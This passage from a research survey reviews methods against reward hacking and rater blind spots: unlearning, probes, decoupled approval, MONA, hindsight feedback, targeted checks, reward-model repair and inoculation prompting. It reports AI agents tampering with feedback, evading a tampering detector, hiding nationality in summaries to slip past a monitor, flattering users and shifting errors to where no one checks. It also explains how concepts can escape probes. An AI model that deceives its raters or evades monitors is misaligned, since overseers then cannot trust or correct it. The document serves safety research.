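None of these experiments tried to isolate knowledge of human raters, and doing so would require a monitor that recognizes at least some of the relevant reasoning. Cloud and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on which data and parts of the network the developers choose, and that a policy may not behave coherently after part of it is removed. The low hacking rate also doesn't prove that the remaining network has lost the knowledge, since in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, a policy that had nearly stopped hacking under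 a gold reward could still recognize hacks.

### Filtering and unlearning

Filtering removes unwanted material before training. To filter out knowledge about raters, developers would leave out annotation manuals, studies of raters' errors and the belief model's own outputs. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared filtering with a form of gradient routing that puts each subject into its own removable module. They tested subjects including virology and cybersecurity, on models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removing a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. Filtered models fell further behind ordinary models on the missing subject as model size increased, which is encouraging for using filtering on large systems.

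Filtering works less well when other data teaches much of the same thing. In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues left every story about deadlines out of the training data. The filtered model still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model did after 65 percent of its training, because stories on other topics had taught it most of what it needed. This is close to a worst case for filtering, since children's stories resemble each other more than virology text resembles web pages. Raters' mistakes may be more like the stories than like virology, because novels, psychology textbooks and online arguments are full of people who draw the wrong conclusion from what they see.

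Filtering also depends on finding the material. In studies by Roland et al. and Cloud et al., gradient routing removed capabilities more effectively than filtering when labels were incomplete, probably because of absorption.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge a model has already acquired. One common method trains the model further to scramble its internal representation of a subject. This can look very effective until someone retrains the model. When Cloud and colleagues used the method on a model trained on children's stories, finetuning on just 64 of the forgotten stories reversed most of the effect. Knowledge removed by filtering or by deleting modules is harder, but not impossible, to restore. Roland and colleagues tested recovery with about half a million tokens of the removed material. They expect that far more data would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model,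 which never learned it.

This is a serious problem for a policy that continues to learn from people. Every rating that rewards bad work is an example of the knowledge that the developers tried to remove, so training on raw ratings after unlearning could restore that knowledge.

### Training against internal probes

Developers could also use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect when the policy is considering what raters will miss. They could then lower the reward whenever the probe detects this reasoning. But training could hide the reasoning from the probe without ending it.

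Fel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of penalty. A penalty on expression discourages a concept from appearing in the model's activity or output. A penalty on reliance lets the model represent a concept but discourages it from using that concept to make a decision. This penalty grows with the square of how much the decision would change if the concept changed. Under it, a model that screens job applicants may detect an applicant's gender as long as the score doesn't depend on gender.

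It seems better to target a policy's reliance on its knowledge of raters than the knowledge itself. A policy needs to predict what people will believe to explain its work clearly, but those predictions should not determine what work it does. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, penalizing this reliance reduced sycophancy even though the preference data that caused the sycophancy stayed the same, and the models kept their general abilities.

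The researchers then checked what probes could still read after training. They found three ways in which a concept can escape:

- It can move to a different direction in the network's activity, where the old probe misses it but a newly fitted one finds it.
- It can disappear from the layer that the probe reads.
- It can remain in a form that no linear probe detects.

To illustrate the last case, suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when a concept is absent, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when it is present. The average is 0 in both cases, so a probe that relies on a difference in averages can't detect the concept. But squaring the activity reveals it, because the result is 0 when the concept is absent and 1 when it is present. Fel and colleagues found this kind of leftover information in vision models after using two standard techniques for erasing a concept.

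In most of their settings, however, a newly fitted linear probe recovered the concept. The original probe also remained largely reliable if no gradient passed through its reading. When the gradient did pass through, training suppressed reward hacking but badly damaged the probe used to detect it. A developer using only that probe could not have told whether the model had lost the concept or now represented it differently.

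These results are more encouraging than the usual warnings about training against a probe, but fitting a new probe requires new, correctly labeled examples. Such examples are easier to get for reward hacking in code than for the thought that a rater won't notice something. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models might hide concepts in ways these experiments did not produce.

Meek and colleagues avoid the problem by never training against the probe and using it only when the finished model is running. They intervene only when activity in the direction associated with hacking exceeds a threshold, and then reduce it to that threshold. On programming tasks with deliberately broken tests, this significantly reduced hacking with little loss of ability. Because the probe is not used in training, training does not push the model to evade it. However, the policy keeps whatever it has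 learned about its evaluators, and the method has to be applied whenever the model runs.

### What a policy can work out for itself

Even perfect separation hides only the belief model's contents from the policy, and a capable policy may be able to reconstruct some of them. When raters are wrong only because they lack a fact, a policy can predict their mistake by considering what the log looks like without that fact. For this case, Lang and Forré's belief model is the network that supplies the true features, shown only what the rater saw. It contains no special knowledge of people, so separating it from the policy protects very little.

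Keeping the belief model separate protects more when raters have all the evidence and misread it, or when they differ from one another. A policy might infer from general knowledge of people that tired raters skim long proofs, but probably not which false step most of them accept, or which of two raters always checks the installed packages. Designers would have to collect such facts from real raters at some expense, and a policy trained on a corrected reward would have few other ways to learn them, so these facts most deserve protection.

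If developers keep training a policy on its conversations with millions of users, it can gradually learn from their reactions where people go wrong. Keeping the belief model separate then delays the policy's discovery of these blind spots but doesn't prevent it, so any lasting protection has to work even when the policy knows about them.

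## Designs that make knowledge of blind spots useless

If a policy will eventually discover where its raters go wrong, designers can try to keep it from benefiting from that knowledge. Belief-aware training attempts this by correcting for raters' mistaken beliefs. If the correction is exact, the policy earns no reward for fooling raters by hovering in front of the camera. Other designs don't need an exact correction and instead change what raters judge, when they judge it, how often someone checks them, or what the policy learns from being rewarded for a trick.

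### Feedback on actions the policy did not take

A policy can exploit a blind spot that already exists, but it can also create one, for example by pushing the camera aside. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, deal with the second possibility, which they call tampering. Their method has four steps:

1. The policy draws two actions independently from the same probabilities, one to carry out and one to ask about.
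2. It carries out the first action, which may interfere with the feedback.
3. A supervisor says how good the other action would be, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. Training makes the action the policy asked about more or less likely, depending on the answer.

Suppose the supervisor scores working as 1 and pressing a button as 0, but the button adds 10 to whatever score the system records. The policy currently does each half the time. In ordinary training, pressing is recorded as 10 and working as 1, so the policy learns to press. Under decoupled approval, the policy presses the button half the time whichever action it asks about, which adds an average of 5 to both scores. Working then averages 6 and pressing 5, so training favors working.

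The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in that world records the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its own score by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
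| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained with a detector learned to get past it by moving each block a little at a time. With decoupled approval, the agent tampered no more often than when trained with a reward it could not alter, although the supervisor did not try to penalize tampering. Its average return was slightly lower. An agent trained with a second version of the method, which used a different learning algorithm, tampered in 12 percent of episodes.

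The supervisor was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to imagine where an action leads without seeing anyone take it, and do so very often, since training took about 100 million steps.

The mathematical guarantee also assumes that tampering changes every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that some actions might raise only their own scores. A rater's blind spot has this effect. Someone who mistakes hovering for a grasp will overrate hovering whenever the policy queries it, even when the policy carries out a different action. Decoupled approval therefore does more to stop a policy from creating blind spots than from exploiting existing ones.

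### No reward for later effects

A policy can also set up a deception in one step and profit from it several steps later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the reward for this kind of planning. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, chooses the action a in situation s that maximizes

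r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The policy can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer at the time.

In one experiment, an agent on a grid should push one block into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. With ordinary training, the agent blocks the camera's view and then pushes in two blocks, collecting the reward twice. Under MONA, blocking the view earns no immediate reward, and the overseer sees no use in it, so the agent doesn't learn to do it.

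In another experiment, a language model summarized each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing the nationality on an application greatly reduced this model's accuracy but had no effect on the model trained with MONA. Both models received the same feedback, but MONA gave the summary no credit for the decision that followed it.

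A drawback of MONA is that the policy can't learn good plans that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct.

MONA also does not prevent deceptions that take only one step. According to its theorem, the policy has no incentive to control later rewards, but it still has an incentive to make the overseer approve of the current action. A single answer can be sycophantic or contain a proof with a false step that raters tend to accept. The apple experiment shows the same limit in an agent trained on approval of the action carried out, which is also short-sighted training. The agent did not go looking for the blocks, but it moved them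 when it happened to pass by. Designers can shorten the steps, but this helps only if raters can judge each short step correctly.

### Judging after the consequences

*RLHS* lets evaluators see how things turned out before they give feedback. For example, a customer asks a shopping chatbot about televisions and decides whether to buy one. A separate model then simulates the result, in which the customer might discover that the television lacks the 8K resolution they needed. The evaluator rates the chatbot only after seeing this result. The simulation can run without access to the conversation, so false promises can't change what it shows about the television, and the chatbot gains nothing by making them.

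Language models played the customers and evaluators during training. The researchers then recruited 200 people to test two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. They scored how well each choice served the customer, from −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one, with 0 for buying nothing.

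| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally right after the conversation, though one was misleading them. Hindsight reveals the difference by giving raters more evidence, which brings their beliefs closer to what happened and so shrinks the blind spot itself. But it works only for consequences that appear within the simulated period, and a security vulnerability may go unnoticed for years. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so hindsight would not have exposed a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase.

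Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes brings back the planning that MONA removes. They tested a related design on the loan task. To score a summary, they had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval. Once again, the model being trained hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy detected it. MONA did not prevent this, because the approval now depended on the later loan decision.

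The two methods differ on whether evaluators should see outcomes. It seems best to base the choice on whether the policy can influence the evidence. A chatbot can't change a television's resolution, so hindsight suits advice about televisions. The objection is serious for an agent that writes its own tests or edits the records, because it can make a bad outcome look good.

### Sending checks where raters are likely wrong

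Knowing where the blind spots are also helps overseers. They can use the belief model and a rough estimate of what happened to predict each episode's overestimation error, then reserve full-view checks for the episodes with the largest predicted errors. The estimate can be good enough to rank episodes even if it is too crude to serve as a reward.

Suppose raters have misjudged 50 of 1,000 episodes, and overseers can fully check 100. Checking 100 at random catches 5 of the misjudged episodes on average. If the belief model ranks 80 percent of the misjudged episodes among its top 100, checking those 100 catches 40.

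This advantage may not last. If the policy is penalized whenever a check catches it, training favors errors that the belief model ranks low. Similarly, the policies in Ward and colleagues' experiments moved to hacks that the monitor missed. Suppose all 50 misjudged episodes end up ranked outside the top 100.

| How overseers use 100 checks | Caught at first | Caught after the policy shifts |
|---|---|---|
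| All random | 5 | 5 |
| All targeted | 40 | 0 |
| 80 targeted, 20 random | about 32 | about 1 |

After the shift, targeted checks alone would find nothing wrong, and overseers could easily conclude that the policy had become honest. Twenty random checks per batch of 1,000 episodes have about a two-thirds chance of catching at least one error, so a few batches would probably reveal the problem. The overseers could then update the belief model and run more random checks until the model worked again.

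Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* why some outside checks are necessary. They study a fixed grader that accepts some wrong answers. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, so the record of training would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. No analysis of that record alone can detect the errors, however much data it contains. A belief model must also get its information from outside that record, either from checks or from assumptions about how people make mistakes.

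Their remedy uses checks to change the training itself. It calculates which change to the policy's weights would make the known errors less likely, then removes the part of that change that would affect how often the grader accepts answers. They assume that the grader never rejects a correct answer. The accepted answers then consist of all the correct ones plus the errors the grader misses, so if the acceptance rate stays the same, correct answers gain whatever probability those errors lose.

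They tried this on a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With checks on every accepted answer, 97.2 percent were correct, and with checks on a random quarter, 95.2 percent were.

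The task offered one obvious way to cheat, so the correction could use a random quarter of the answers to estimate what the rest looked like. The theorem assumes that the checks cover every error the policy makes, although Moya and colleagues note that partial coverage can be enough if the checked errors move training in the right direction. Targeted checks may not have that effect, because they mostly find errors that the belief model already predicts. Checking a quarter of the answers would also take 250 checks instead of 100 if the grader accepted all 1,000 episodes in the example above.

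Overseers also have to decide how much to spend on checks and how much on ordinary ratings. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice with simple classification tasks. Reliable labels cost a fictitious $1 each, and cheap labels from a small language model cost 10 cents. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels and then on the reliable ones. Buying only cheap labels worked best with budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best at $256 to $512, and buying only reliable labels worked best with larger budgets.

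They also tried saving the reliable labels for the examples the model was least sure about. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77 to 79 percent, about as much as accuracy varied randomly between runs. With $65 or with more than $1,000, it made no difference. This is only weak evidence against targeting by a belief model, because a belief model is used to find cases where raters are confidently wrong, rather than cases where a model is unsure. But the errors in the cheap labels were also fixed, whereas a policy's errors can shift during training to cases nobody checks.

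### Repairing the reward model

Designers can also use what they know about blind spots to correct the grader. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five known biases of reward models: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They took comparisons in which neither answer showed a given bias, had a language model rewrite the rejected answer to add it, and left the preferred answer unchanged. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model that adding jargon or flattery doesn't make an answer better.

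The repair reduced the reward models' disagreement with the majority of human judges from 39.4 to 32.5 percent of test pairs. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and jargon, but for sycophancy it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent. The reward models had already favored sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the repair widened that gap.

That result shows the limit of using human opinion as the standard. If people like flattery because they mistake it for accuracy, a reward model that disagrees with them may be right. A bias that people and the reward model share would not show up as an error. Designers would need labels from people with a fuller view to fix such blind spots.

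They would also need to know which biases to look for. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to find them without a preset list. The language model reads two answers and suggests which feature led the reward model to score one higher. The researchers test each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the scores move as predicted both times, the suggestion counts as a success, and they train the language model to produce more like it. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including one for precise-sounding statements of uncertainty.

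They then repaired three reward models with pairs built around these habits and trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data for comparison. The table gives scores on RewardHackBench, a test of how well reward models resist superficial tricks.

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
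| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

More than half of each improvement came from ordinary data, so the totals overstate how much knowledge of the biases contributed. The strongest reward model hardly improved. Both repair studies tested reward models on fixed sets of answers, which cannot show what a policy will find when it searches for high scores. Baldo and colleagues' retrained reward model looked sound on ordinary test data, but a new policy then exploited it in new ways.

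### Telling the policy that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting leaves the reward for the shortcut in place and tries to change what the model learns from it. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the bad behavior, then remove it when they deploy the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) use the example of asking for code that works only on the provided test case. The model can then learn to write such code when asked, rather than in general. They suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly elicits the behavior from the model before training, because they expect it to give the strongest protection.

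In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models trained with such an instruction exploited a loophole almost every time, but almost never did once the researchers removed the instruction. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also used the method, as part of high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

The method does not hide blind spots from the model. One of Jose and Stastny's prompts lists ways to cheat on the tests, gives a worked example of exiting early, and asks the model to reward hack at every opportunity. The reason it gives is that this will help developers understand their environments. A similar prompt for training with human raters might tell the model that the raters see only the log and that a good rating is all that matters here. The model would learn where its raters fail and practice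 misleading them. Its good behavior later would depend on it treating deployment as a different situation.

That distinction can be fragile. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that telling an inoculated model "You are evil" easily brought the suppressed behavior back. In a model trained on insecure code, even an instruction to write secure code brought it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11 to 6 percent in one experiment, but that some harmless-looking prompts, including one asking for a helpful, honest and harmless character, raised the rate again. With a different inoculation prompt, the rate was 2 percent without any system prompt and up to 13 percent with some of the prompts tested. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced part of the inoculation instruction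 with a special token. Every cue that resembled the training prompt still increased misalignment, although none contained the token.

An ordinary instruction could trigger exploitation in a policy inoculated against exploiting raters. For example, an auditor who writes that a reviewer will judge the work from its log may come close to repeating the training prompt. Nobody has tested this case, but it fits the pattern in these results. If it happens, the policy would be least reliable when somebody is about to check its work.

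Africa and Holmes try to solve the problem by using a new token as the whole instruction and deleting it before deployment, so that users can't type it. On their main tasks, typing back an English instruction made 12 to 32 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 8 percent with the deleted token. They conclude that the method hides the behavior without removing it, and an attacker with access to a model's weights could recover much of it in two of the three models. The method also failed on sycophancy. One model affirmed users' wrong answers 27.4 percent of the time, compared with 29.8 percent without any inoculation and 17.7 percent with an English instruction.

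*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a different repair, in which the researchers put the instruction back after inoculation and train the model to answer as it would without the instruction. The oversight labels in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* rest on a similar idea but are meant to carry good behavior over to better oversight, whereas inoculation only separates the bad behavior from normal use. So far, the evidence for these labels comes from two deliberately small experiments.
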